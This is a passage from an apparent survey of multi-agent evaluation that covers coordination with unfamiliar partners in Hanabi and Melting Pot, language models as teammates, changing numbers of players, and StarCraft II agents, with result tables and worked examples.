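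| Agent | With its own copies | With agents made separately by the same method | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows a written human playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
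| The same, with the playbook supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, with the playbook supplied | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

IPPO with extra randomness has the highest score with separately trained agents, 24.43, but when paired with bots trained on human games it does no better than plain IPPO. Its separately trained agents play well together because the training method leads them all to the same way of playing, which is not how people play. The programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote are weaker Hanabi players, but their scores drop less when the partner changes. The last agent combines the two approaches by learning through self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's moves, much as the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus trained with a penalty for departing from human habits.

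The second column of scores has become the usual measure, mostly because it takes little effort to produce. Ideally, several laboratories would each write their own version of a method and pair the resulting agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, simulated this with Other-Play in the card game Yōkai. They changed details such as the network type and the learning schedule to make 22 versions of the code, and trained each version eight times. Half of the versions never learned to play well with their own copies, so they couldn't be used in the comparison. Among the other eleven, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions 4.85, so separate training runs were a fair substitute for separately written code. But all the versions came from one team and used one method, so the result doesn't extend to partners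 who learned in some other way, and the table shows how much that can matter.

People are partners of that kind. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. This time, teams that ran out of lives kept their points. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Such trials are small and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers bots as a substitute. These bots, which are the ones in the table, first imitated more than 100,000 human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. People may also care about more than the score. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a Hanabi team's final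 score only weakly predicts how much the human player likes the AI teammate.

### Melting Pot's protocol

In Hanabi and the lever game, a stranger can misunderstand an agent but has no reason to take advantage of it. Most of Melting Pot's games allow both. The agents first practice in a substrate, as Leibo and colleagues call the world without its players. They then face a scenario, in which a background population of bots that they have never met takes some of the seats. For every other seat, the tester draws an agent at random from the focal population, the group under test. Nobody learns any more during the test, and the score is the focal per-capita return:

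*R̄* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

Here *R*ᵢ is the total reward of the player in seat *i*, *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal seat and 0 for a bot's seat, and *m* is the number of focal seats. If three focal players earn 10, 20 and 30 points while five bots earn 100 each, the score is 20.

The mix of players determines what a scenario tests. In resident mode, focal players are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few outsiders join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and often have to notice and adapt to the majority's customs. Universalization mode, which fills every seat with copies of one agent, exposes agents that rely on a fixed division of labor. If one agent has learned only to fetch and another only to deliver, they may do well as a pair, but a team made up only of copies of the fetcher can't deliver anything.

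The score deliberately leaves out the bots' rewards. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total for all players would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so it couldn't be used to score the whole suite. But because the bots' rewards don't count, an agent can raise its score by taking from the bots. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much the bots earn and how equally they share it.

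### The first results, from 2021

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which agents received the group's average reward instead of their own. For comparison, they included an agent that moved at random and "exploiters", which trained directly on the test scenario. They scaled the results on each scenario so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1.

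The prosocial agents show most clearly what testing with strangers adds. In the games based on Bach or Stravinsky and on the stag hunt, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but fell closer to random play in the test scenarios. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each for catching a stag together, a hunter who chases a hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone earns nothing. Agents that share their rewards learn always to go for the stag, and earn 4 each when they play together. With a partner who chases hares, they earn nothing, whereas an agent that noticed and switched would earn 2. According to Leibo and colleagues, the prosocial agents did worse in the test scenarios because they had met only cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

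Clean Up was the exception. Somebody has to leave the apples and clean the river, which earns that player nothing directly, and only the prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than at random. Even the exploiters, which had trained on the test itself, did badly because each pursued its own reward. In most substrates, the bots also earned more when playing with prosocial agents, but only the secondary measure shows this because the main score leaves out the bots' rewards.

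The prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones overall, partly because they were exploited. Another reason is that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and some learn to do very little. Low scores with strangers can also mean that an agent never learned the game. No agent beat random play in the two cooking games even in training, so their low scores there aren't evidence about how well they play with unfamiliar partners.

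These figures come from 2021 algorithms, so they are weak evidence of what agents could do now. The more lasting finding is that agents with similar training scores performed very differently with strangers.

### A contest and its hard-coded winner

The Melting Pot contest tested the protocol on agents from outside the benchmark's team. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final phase ran their entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Most entries played each scenario 80 times. The entries averaged about 1.2 on a scale where 1 matches the best earlier baseline agent.

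According to the organizers, the winner was a policy written by hand for the specific substrates. Melting Pot's open approach to training allows this, and teams could study the substrates in advance because only the co-players were secret. But the benchmark was meant to compare ways of producing agents that can handle strangers, and a win by a policy that learned nothing does not settle that comparison.

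In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what the high scorers were good at. The team included Joel Leibo, who worked on the original Melting Pot, and Rakshit Trivedi, first author of the contest report. They started from the organizers' labels for whether each scenario demands each of 16 things, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Some labels always appeared together, which left 13 distinct ones. The researchers kept the seven that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

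For each entry, their statistical model estimates seven abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₇, and a base rate, *ρ*, each between 0 and 1. For each ability *j*, the model uses *θ*ⱼ if the scenario requires that ability and *ρ* if it doesn't. The expected score is the product of these seven numbers, so strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.9 and a convention-following ability of 0.5. Its expected score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in a scenario that requires none of the abilities, and 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.27, in one that requires only convention following. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, starting with every ability level equally likely and shifting towards the levels that best explain the entry's actual scores.

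High-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did better in scenarios whose labels listed no demand for cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and cooperating with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

There are several reasons to treat this as a suggestion rather than a finding:

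- A capable agent would have a high base rate even if nobody had tried to exploit the contest, since moving and gathering efficiently helps everywhere. Tešić and colleagues mention this possibility themselves.
- The base rate enters the product up to seven times, so small differences in it have large effects. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the expected score for a scenario without demands from 0.48 to 0.70.
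- Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, and the estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differ between entries.
- The model ignores the substrate. If most scenarios that demand reciprocity take place in one difficult world, an entry that is bad at that world will seem bad at reciprocity.
- The team checked its predictions on a fifth of the data, but it appears to have divided the data by blocks of five episodes, not by scenario. Other blocks from the same scenarios were therefore in the fitting data, which is an easier test than predicting scores in a new scenario.

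A defender of Melting Pot could reply that the problem is the choice of scenarios, not the protocol. The protocol only specifies how to combine a world with unfamiliar players, and designers can choose players whose behavior matters. Tešić and colleagues' recommendations for future contests fit this reply because they concern the labels. They suggest avoiding duplicates, covering each demand with more scenarios, and making sure that each one really makes the task harder. Designers could go further and borrow the check that Ellis and colleagues used on StarCraft, by running a policy that ignores all other players through every candidate scenario and dropping those where it does well.

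This reply deals with most of the complaint. If every scenario required cooperation, a hand-written policy would have to cooperate to pass, and it would deserve its score. But even with better scenarios, researchers couldn't tell whether a high score came from a learning method or from a programmer who had studied the world. To find out, they would have to hide some of the worlds as well as the players. Melting Pot doesn't hide the worlds, so that unfamiliar terrain can't explain a failure.

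### Language models among strangers

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models play with strangers in nine small games with shared payoffs, and models from late 2025 mostly did badly. They might have been expected to do well, because they can start playing after reading the rules, without a training run that would give them private habits for the game.

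In one of the games, Ann sees either a cat or a dog and Ben has to name it. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Ann can signal by leaving a light on or off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Ben sees the animal himself. Each can also quit for a small reward. If they have agreed on a code, the team scores 10 by using the light. Without a code, Ben is right half the time and the team averages zero, so with a stranger Ann should remove the wall, which gives the team 5.

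Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself, and self-play would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.2, playing as Ben, took the light to mean a dog. Each model described its own reading as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right answer and removed the wall.

Some models played worse when told that their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games, but in only about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that it was playing with an identical instance of itself. In the rest of those games it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. A short instruction to avoid signals that had an equally good alternative made the models remove the wall, but it also made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a code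 by playing.

Hayler and colleagues had each language model write a program in one attempt, and separately written programs often clashed. A year later, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* used newer models that could test and revise their programs, and the separately written programs worked together much better. On the six layouts of Overcooked V2, separate programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218 together, while ordinary self-play agents from separate runs had scored between −81 and 40.

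Strangers that come from the same language model have a lot in common because they draw on the same training text. But programs by different companies' models also did better together than earlier methods had done with partners of the same kind, and GPT-6 Astra's programs beat those methods even though the model couldn't name any of the six layouts when asked. People who cooperate with strangers also rely on shared background knowledge, so a test that removed it entirely would be less realistic. We can't tell from the scores how much of the success would remain with a partner that had learned from different text.

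There is less evidence on how language models play with strangers whose interests differ from their own. In Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues found that models that prospered with copies of themselves were easy for others to exploit, much like the prosocial agents in Melting Pot. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, was a broader test. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind simulator in which agents describe their actions in words and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest put entrants' agents among unfamiliar characters in negotiations and in situations where everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. In 2025, the organizers reported that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

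*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers twenty games in which players create value together and compete over how to divide it. Four are based on real relationships, including the joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD panels. In each game, an agent chooses a single number, how much to cooperate. Researchers can train each agent on its own payoff, the group's payoff, or a mixture that gives weight to the partners it depends on, without changing the game's payoffs. This repeats Melting Pot's comparison of selfish and prosocial agents, but in games whose equilibria are known.

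The platform's main study trained 16 reinforcement learning algorithms and didn't test language models, so it can't yet fill the gap. It does include 101 simple policies that each cooperate by a fixed amount, which could serve as standard unfamiliar partners for any agent. But a partner that never reacts can't be deterred or won over, so these policies could show whether an agent recognizes an uncooperative partner or one it can exploit, but not whether it can build trust.

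## What does a changing number of players add?

Most tests with unfamiliar players fix the number of players. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that even methods for working with unfamiliar partners often assume that the number and type of teammates stay the same throughout a game. The number of players can differ between games, fall as players are eliminated, or rise and fall as players join and leave.

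### From two players to five

Hanabi has the best record of scores by team size, because its rules and its maximum of 25 points barely depend on how many people play. Bard and colleagues reported these average self-play scores in 2019:

| Agent | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Learned, 100 million steps | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
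| ACHA | Learned, over 20 billion steps | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| SmartBot | Hand-written | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written, using a code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

Both learned agents did much worse with five players than with two, although ACHA had 200 times as much practice as Rainbow. But WTFWThat improved with every extra player and scored nearly the maximum with five, even though a larger team starts with the same eight information tokens and has more hands to describe.

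WTFWThat's code comes from a family of puzzles about hats. *Yet Another Hat Game* (2010) describes a version in which players stand in a line wearing gray or brown hats, and each sees only the hats in front. Starting from the back, they take turns guessing their own color aloud. Gray counts as 0 and brown as 1. The first player adds up all the hats she can see and says "gray" if the total is even and "brown" if it is odd. Her guess is right only half the time, but it lets everyone else guess correctly. The second player sees every hat in that total except his own, so he can work out his color by subtraction. The third has heard the second player's color and can do the same, and so on down the line.

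The Hanabi program HatBot uses this trick with five players. Each player holds four cards, so Ann can recommend eight actions to a teammate, playing or discarding any one of the four. She also has eight kinds of hint, because she can tell any of her four teammates about a color or a number. Suppose the team numbers the recommendations, with 0 to 3 for playing the first to fourth card and 4 to 7 for discarding the first to fourth. It also numbers the hints, with 0 to 3 for a number hint to Ben, Cleo, Dan or Eve, and 4 to 7 for a color hint to them in the same order.

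Ann uses rules that everyone knows to assign 2 to Ben, 5 to Cleo, 0 to Dan and 6 to Eve. The total is 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so she gives Cleo a color hint. Cleo sees the other three hands and works out that their numbers add up to 8, which leaves 0. Her own number must be 5, so she should discard her second card. Ben sees numbers that add up to 11, which leaves 3, so his own number is 5 − 3 = 2 and he should play his third card. Dan and Eve work out their numbers the same way. All four players learn what to do from one hint, without needing to know which color Ann mentioned.

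With two players, each holds five cards, so Ann has ten possible recommendations to convey. But she has only two kinds of hint, because there is only one other player to receive them. WTFWThat uses a related code that conveys information about the cards instead of recommending actions, but it has the same weakness. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such codes nearly solve five-player Hanabi but had scored only 17.8 with two players.

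A learning agent is unlikely to find the code by chance, because it works only if the whole team uses it. If Ann alone starts adding up recommendations, her hints just confuse the others. So the falling scores of 2019 reflect the limits of the learning methods more than any increase in the game's difficulty.

Results from later agents support this reading. When agents explore by making random moves during training, their teammates can't tell what a move means. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes SAD, a method that lets teammates see, during training only, the move an agent would have preferred. Its best agents averaged 24.01 with two players and still reached 23.01 with five. After 72 hours of training, the agents for three to five players were still improving. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky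 and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which learns by self-play and then searches for a better move at each turn. Sokota and colleagues say it set a new state of the art for every team size.

That record may hold only among agents that learn, because *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) lists WTFWThat with added search at 24.96 for four players and 24.94 for five. These scores don't measure how well an agent would play with teammates that don't share its code.

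### One agent for every team size

Researchers usually train a separate Hanabi agent for each team size, partly because the standard software describes the game as a string of bits, and adding a player changes the string's length and the list of legal moves. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes both the game and the legal moves in text, so an extra player adds only a few lines. Its agent, R3D2, scores each legal move separately instead of choosing from a fixed list, and it can practice with two, three, four and five players at once.

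The version trained on all four sizes did about as well as the specialists with the same training budget. Sudhakar and colleagues also built mixed teams, in which some players had trained at the size of the test game and others at a different size. Agents that had trained with more players were generally the better teammates. A comparison agent that read the text but kept a fixed list of moves transferred less well, particularly from large teams to small ones. Part of the apparent difficulty with an unfamiliar number of players therefore comes from the data format.

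Language models read text anyway and need no change to play in a larger team. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them at every size from two to five, with the same model in every seat. They used three set-ups, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- In *Watson*, the model sees the state of the game and what direct hints have told each player.
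- In *Sherlock*, the software also lists every color and number each card could still be, and the prompt adds strategy advice and instructions to estimate probabilities step by step.
- In *Mycroft*, the model gets no such list. It writes down its own deductions each turn and receives its notes on the next.

The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, and their scores tended to fall as the team grew. In the Watson set-up, o3 led with two, three and four players but finished 0.9 points behind DeepSeek-R1 with five. Each model played only ten games per team size, so a gap like that could easily be luck. Teams that ran out of lives kept their points, so the scoring was more lenient than in the table. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher.

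Ramesh and colleagues suggest that language models may cope with different team sizes better than specialized agents, because the scores of one such agent, R3D2, fell from over 20 with two players to about 15 with five. But those R3D2 teams combined agents from separate training runs, whereas the language models played with copies of themselves. When R3D2 played with its own copies, it still scored about 18 in five-player games. The language models also started from lower scores, so they had less room to fall.

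The Mycroft set-up gives one reason larger teams should be harder. Every player keeps notes on what each of the others knows, so a pair keeps two sets of notes and a team of five keeps twenty. o3 scored about 1.2 points lower in this set-up than in Sherlock, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 lower. These figures are averages over all team sizes, so they show that keeping notes is hard, but not that it gets harder as the team grows.

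### When players drop out

A Hanabi team has the same members from start to finish. In games with elimination, the players partly control how many of them remain, and each elimination can change who should help whom.

Suppose three powers survive in Diplomacy, and Ann has 16 centers, Ben 12 and Cleo 6. Ben could probably take some of Cleo's centers, but if he and Ann split all six equally, Ann reaches 19, one more than she needs to win. Ben should therefore defend Cleo, even if they have fought for years. Cleo's incentives change too. If she expects to be eliminated next year, she has little reason to keep a promise, because nobody will be able to punish her for breaking it.

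In Werewolf, information becomes more valuable as players are eliminated. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, seven players are left after the first night if the doctor never saves anyone. If the villagers know nothing, so that each day's vote removes a random player, the village then wins about 23% of the time. Learning for certain who one of the werewolves is would raise its chances to 47%. With only three players left, one of them a werewolf, the same knowledge would raise its chances from 33% to 100%. Each vote also matters more when fewer players are left. Two werewolves need two villagers to vote with them for a majority among seven players, but only one among five.

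Elimination changes which bets are worth taking in tournament poker, where chips have no cash value and prizes depend on who lasts longest. Suppose three players remain, Ann and Ben with 45 chips each and Cleo with 10, and the last two each win the same prize. Poker players often estimate their prospects with the Independent Chip Model, which assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals her share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place. By this estimate, Ann has an 87% chance of a prize. If Ben bets everything, Ann should fold even a hand that would beat his 80% of the time, because calling would lower her chance of a prize from about 87% to 80%. In a game played for the chips themselves, she should call with any hand that wins more than half the time. If Ann does call, Cleo is sure of a prize without taking part in the hand. Poker tests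 that score chips or big blinds per hand, as Game Arena does, omit these effects of elimination.

None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of elimination. Game Arena came closest when it changed the rules of Werewolf, but it changed several at once, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in the village's win rate came from letting tied votes eliminate nobody. Melting Pot would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could make the removal of zapped players permanent without changing anything else.

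### Players who come and go

Eliminated players don't usually come back, and nobody takes their place. When players can also join, an agent has to work out what each newcomer is like while the game continues. Rahman and colleagues designed their method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), for a single agent in such a team. It works in four steps:

1. A network with memory summarizes how each teammate has behaved so far as a list of numbers of fixed length.
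2. A second network uses these summaries to predict how likely each teammate is to make each possible move.
3. A third estimates how good any combination of moves would be for the agent. It adds up one term for each player and one for each pair of players.
4. The agent averages these estimates over the predicted moves of its teammates and picks the move with the highest average.

The third step uses the formula

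*Q*(*a*) = Σⱼ *Q*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ *Q*ⱼₖ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ)

where *a*ⱼ is player *j*'s move. The same networks produce every term, so a new teammate only makes the sum longer. The formula also keeps the work manageable. With nine teammates and six possible moves each, there are about 10 million combinations to consider for each of the agent's own moves, but only about 1,400 terms for single players and pairs.

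Rahman and colleagues trained agents in teams of up to three and tested them in teams of up to five. In foraging, players must combine their strength to pick up objects. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must corner their prey together, and in FortAttack, defenders shoot attackers who try to reach a fort. Teammates left after a limited time or, in FortAttack, when someone shot them, and they could return after a wait. The table gives average rewards in the test, with 95% confidence intervals.

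| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL (the better of two versions) | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 37.61 ± 1.69 | 16.82 ± 1.92 |
| Graph network, with predicted moves as an extra input | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 30.87 ± 0.95 | 8.12 ± 0.74 |
| Graph network alone | 2.07 ± 0.13 | 8.88 ± 1.57 | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
| Ordinary learner, with blanks for absent players | 1.41 ± 0.14 | 20.57 ± 1.95 | −3.51 ± 0.60 |

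A graph network treats players as connected points and can take in any number of them. In foraging, that ability accounted for most of GPL's advantage over the ordinary learner. In Wolfpack, the graph network did not help by itself, and the agent did well only when it also predicted its teammates' actions. In FortAttack, the graph network alone closed about half of the gap between the ordinary learner and GPL, and giving it predicted moves as an extra input added little. Rahman and colleagues attribute GPL's lead to how it scores combinations of moves. GPL learned the value of shooting an attacker partly from other defenders' successes, while the ordinary learner had to hit one itself first.

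This is good evidence that an agent can handle more teammates than it trained with. It is weaker evidence that an agent can handle players joining and leaving, because players also came and went in training, and there was no comparison with teams of the same size and fixed membership. The newcomers were also of the same types as the teammates in training, so the agents met no new kinds of partner.

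When players can leave, an agent with a limited view can't always tell whether an unseen teammate has left or is just out of sight. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared several ways for an agent to keep track of its teammates. One method, which maintains a set of guesses about the hidden situation, was the best at recording which unseen teammates were still present. Another, which compresses what the agent has seen into a summary, was worse at this but earned more reward because it better represented the rest of the world and what teammates were doing. Knowing exactly who was still present therefore mattered little in these games, and a benchmark meant to test that knowledge would need tasks that depend on it.

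*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) instead varies the number of teammates the designer controls. At the start of each game, the environment picks how many players come from the designer's group and fills the remaining seats with outsiders. *Shapley Machine* (2025) uses this set-up in StarCraft battles, among other tasks, with outsiders trained by five earlier methods. The total number of players is fixed for each task, so the paper calls the set-up a special case of openness. The set-up resembles Melting Pot's scenarios, where the tested agents are sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority, but here all players share a goal.

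### An unknown number of players

In Neural MMO, an agent shares its world with up to 127 others and sees only those nearby. Modeling each of them, as GPL does, would be hopeless. The economist Roger Myerson proposed a simpler way to think about such crowds in the late 1990s. In a Poisson game, nobody knows how many players there are, only that the average is *n* and that the chance of exactly *k* players is

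P(*k*) = *e*⁻ⁿ *n*ᵏ / *k*!

Suppose a river needs cleaning, and the number of players present follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*. Everyone present gains 1 if at least one player cleans the river, and cleaning costs a player 0.2. If each player cleans with probability *q*, then one of them, Ann, expects *nq* other cleaners, and the chance that there are none is *e*^(−*nq*). (She doesn't subtract herself from *n*, because her presence makes a large crowd more likely, and in a Poisson game this exactly cancels the subtraction.) Ann gets 0.8 for certain if she cleans and 1 − *e*^(−*nq*) on average if she doesn't. These are equal when *nq* is about 1.6, so in equilibrium each player cleans 40% of the time if the average crowd is 4 and 10% of the time if it is 16.

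If Ann knew there was exactly one other player, she would clean 80% of the time in the equilibrium where both choose at random. What she knows about the number of players therefore changes how she should act, and a researcher can calculate by how much. Few games with mixed motives and an uncertain number of players have a computable standard of good play like this, although the river game has other equilibria when the players can tell each other apart. None of the suites compared earlier includes a Poisson game. Such a game would cover only part of what happens in an open system, because the number of players is fixed before the game begins.

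### The cost of filling the seats

Extra seats make testing expensive in a way that extra hidden cards don't. If *m* policies can each fill any number of *k* seats, and the order of the seats doesn't matter, the number of different line-ups is

(*m* + *k* − 1)! / (*k*! (*m* − 1)!)

Ten policies can fill two seats in 55 ways and eight seats in 24,310. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 games for each ad hoc Hanabi team. At that rate, testing every line-up would take 55,000 games with two seats and more than 24 million with eight. Ramesh and colleagues could have formed 20,349 different teams of five from the 17 language models in their Hanabi study, which may explain why they tested mainly teams made up of copies of one model.

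Roles make the problem worse because Game Arena's eight models can fill the roles in Werewolf in 760,320 ways, and 31,472 games can cover at most about 4% of them. This is one reason almost half of the comparisons between pairs of teammates never occurred.

Researchers can still estimate an average score by drawing line-ups at random, as Melting Pot does, but finding out which combinations work badly is harder. They can test fewer line-ups by placing the tested agent among copies of one other policy. Ten policies then need only 90 line-ups, whatever the number of players. But the partners in each line-up all follow the same conventions, so the test can't show how an agent copes with three teammates who each follow a different one.

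Training also takes more computation. For this reason, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports only four random seeds for each method in five-player Hanabi. Researchers may therefore sample least in the settings where results vary most between line-ups.

### Is it only a matter of scale?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the number of players isn't a separate property. In the formal model, a player's elimination is part of the game state, and an unknown number of players is a kind of hidden information. Playing with five strangers repeats the problem of playing with one. R3D2 and GPL partly support this view, since both made progress partly through an engineering fix, giving the agent an input that can grow.

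The move from two players to three is the clearest case in which an extra player does more than make a game harder, because it removes the guarantee that an equilibrium policy offers in a two-player zero-sum game. For larger numbers, if the sceptic is right that extra players only make a game harder, agents should rank in the same order as the number changes, apart from noise.

In Hanabi, results with two players don't always carry over to larger groups. WTFWThat scored lower than Rainbow with two players but higher than every other agent in the table with three or more. It relies on a code designed for several listeners, so it may be a special case. But learned agents show a similar effect. In the SAD experiments, an extra training exercise in which agents predict information they can't see looked helpful with two players, raising the best score from 24.01 to 24.08, but it lowered the best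 five-player score from 23.01 to 22.25.

These examples concern the number of players at the start of a game. Of the four properties, a number of players that changes during the game has the least evidence behind it. That evidence comes mostly from small cooperative worlds in which teammates leave when a random timer runs out, and nobody has compared the same agents in teams that change and teams that don't. The experiment would not be hard to run in Rahman and colleagues' foraging world. One group of teams would keep three members throughout, and the other would average three while members came and went, with the same types of teammate in both. If the agents ranked the same in both groups, that would be a good reason to drop changing numbers from the list.

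## One complex game or many games that vary one property?

The experiment suggested for the foraging world would change only one feature of a game. Many of the best-known results come instead from researchers trying to win a hard game in its full form. StarCraft II is the clearest example, because both reinforcement learning programs and current language models have played the full game.

### StarCraft II as a single test

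In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II. According to DeepMind's short announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), no earlier program had reached the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why this was hard. A ten-minute game takes thousands of actions, and at each step the program has about 10²⁶ choices, because it can give an order to any subset of its units. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground does worse at first if it starts building aircraft, so it is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by trial and error.

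AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, and its later training penalised it for straying from human play, much as Diplodocus's training did in Diplomacy. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data helped in a simplified set-up with one map and one race. Agents that used no human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the weakest built-in opponent scores 418. Agents that used human data in every way the team tried reached 1,540.

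Hidden information made training harder too. During training, AlphaStar could use both players' positions to estimate who was winning, but it chose its moves without access to the opponent's side. When the estimate also excluded the opponent's side, AlphaStar's average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

StarCraft strategies also beat one another in cycles, like rock, paper and scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version may learn to beat one strategy, forget how to beat another, and repeat the cycle. In the simplified set-up, self-play alone produced a rating of 1,519, almost as high as a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

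To prevent this forgetting, the team trained a league of agents with different jobs:

- *Main agents* play against themselves and everyone else in the league, past versions included, and meet the opponents that beat them more often.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 AI players. In the simplified set-up, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The final agents played anonymously on the official online ladder and finished above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the game's three races. Because the agents were anonymous, people couldn't study AlphaStar and return with a counter-strategy, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge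 that the ladder results don't measure how easily repeated play could exploit it.

Results like these are the best argument for using a single complex game. Cycles, hidden information and an enormous choice of actions all caused difficulty at the same time, and a smaller game might never have made it necessary to build a league.

Language models now also play StarCraft II, which *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) singles out as a test of long-range strategy. How much a win shows about a model's reasoning depends on how much of the game other software handles for it. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) compares its benchmark with three earlier ones and finds that only its own combines full-length games, low-level control, all three races and matches between agents.

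In *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code places buildings and carries out orders. A fast model called JEV picks one command at a time from a list, and GPT-6 Astra occasionally sets goals, such as saving for a new base. Together, the two models won all four games at levels five to seven of the built-in program, at about $3.71 a game. Level seven is the strongest that doesn't cheat. They lost their only game at level eight, where the opponent has extra vision. JEV alone ran out of time at level two without building a second base.

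The same pair won only 7 of 105 small battles in SMAC-Hard, where the models had to direct every unit. Beating the full game at level seven is therefore weak evidence of skill at controlling units, which the SMAC benchmarks test.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) removed the language model from play. A coding agent receives a description of the game and an empty file, experiments until it decides to stop, and writes a program that plays by itself. Against StarCraft II's highest built-in level, which cheats, GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of the 16 games each played. Programs by Claude Fable 5, a model of the previous generation, won none. Neither project tested its agents against people, and the 2017 paper that introduced StarCraft II to researchers called the built-in program narrow and easy to exploit. These results therefore don't show whether a language model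 could match AlphaStar.

### Why a loss is hard to explain

A loss in a complex game is less informative because it has so many possible causes. One of Huang and Xiao's coding agents was writing a program for Freeciv, the Civilization-style game used in CivRealm, and noticed that five settlers had died soon after being built. It blamed enemy attacks and twice built escorts, but neither attempt helped. The game's log then showed that the game had disbanded the settlers because their cities couldn't feed them. An examiner who saw only the final score, 2 wins in 16, might also have blamed hidden enemies.

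The cause of a drop in performance is easier to find when researchers change the game in small steps. GPT-6 Astra's three Freeciv programs won all 48 of their test games against one opponent at normal difficulty. Under seven other settings they won 74% of the games that reached a result, and they did worse mainly when a second opponent joined. This suggests that the number of players caused the drop, because the rest of Freeciv stayed much the same.

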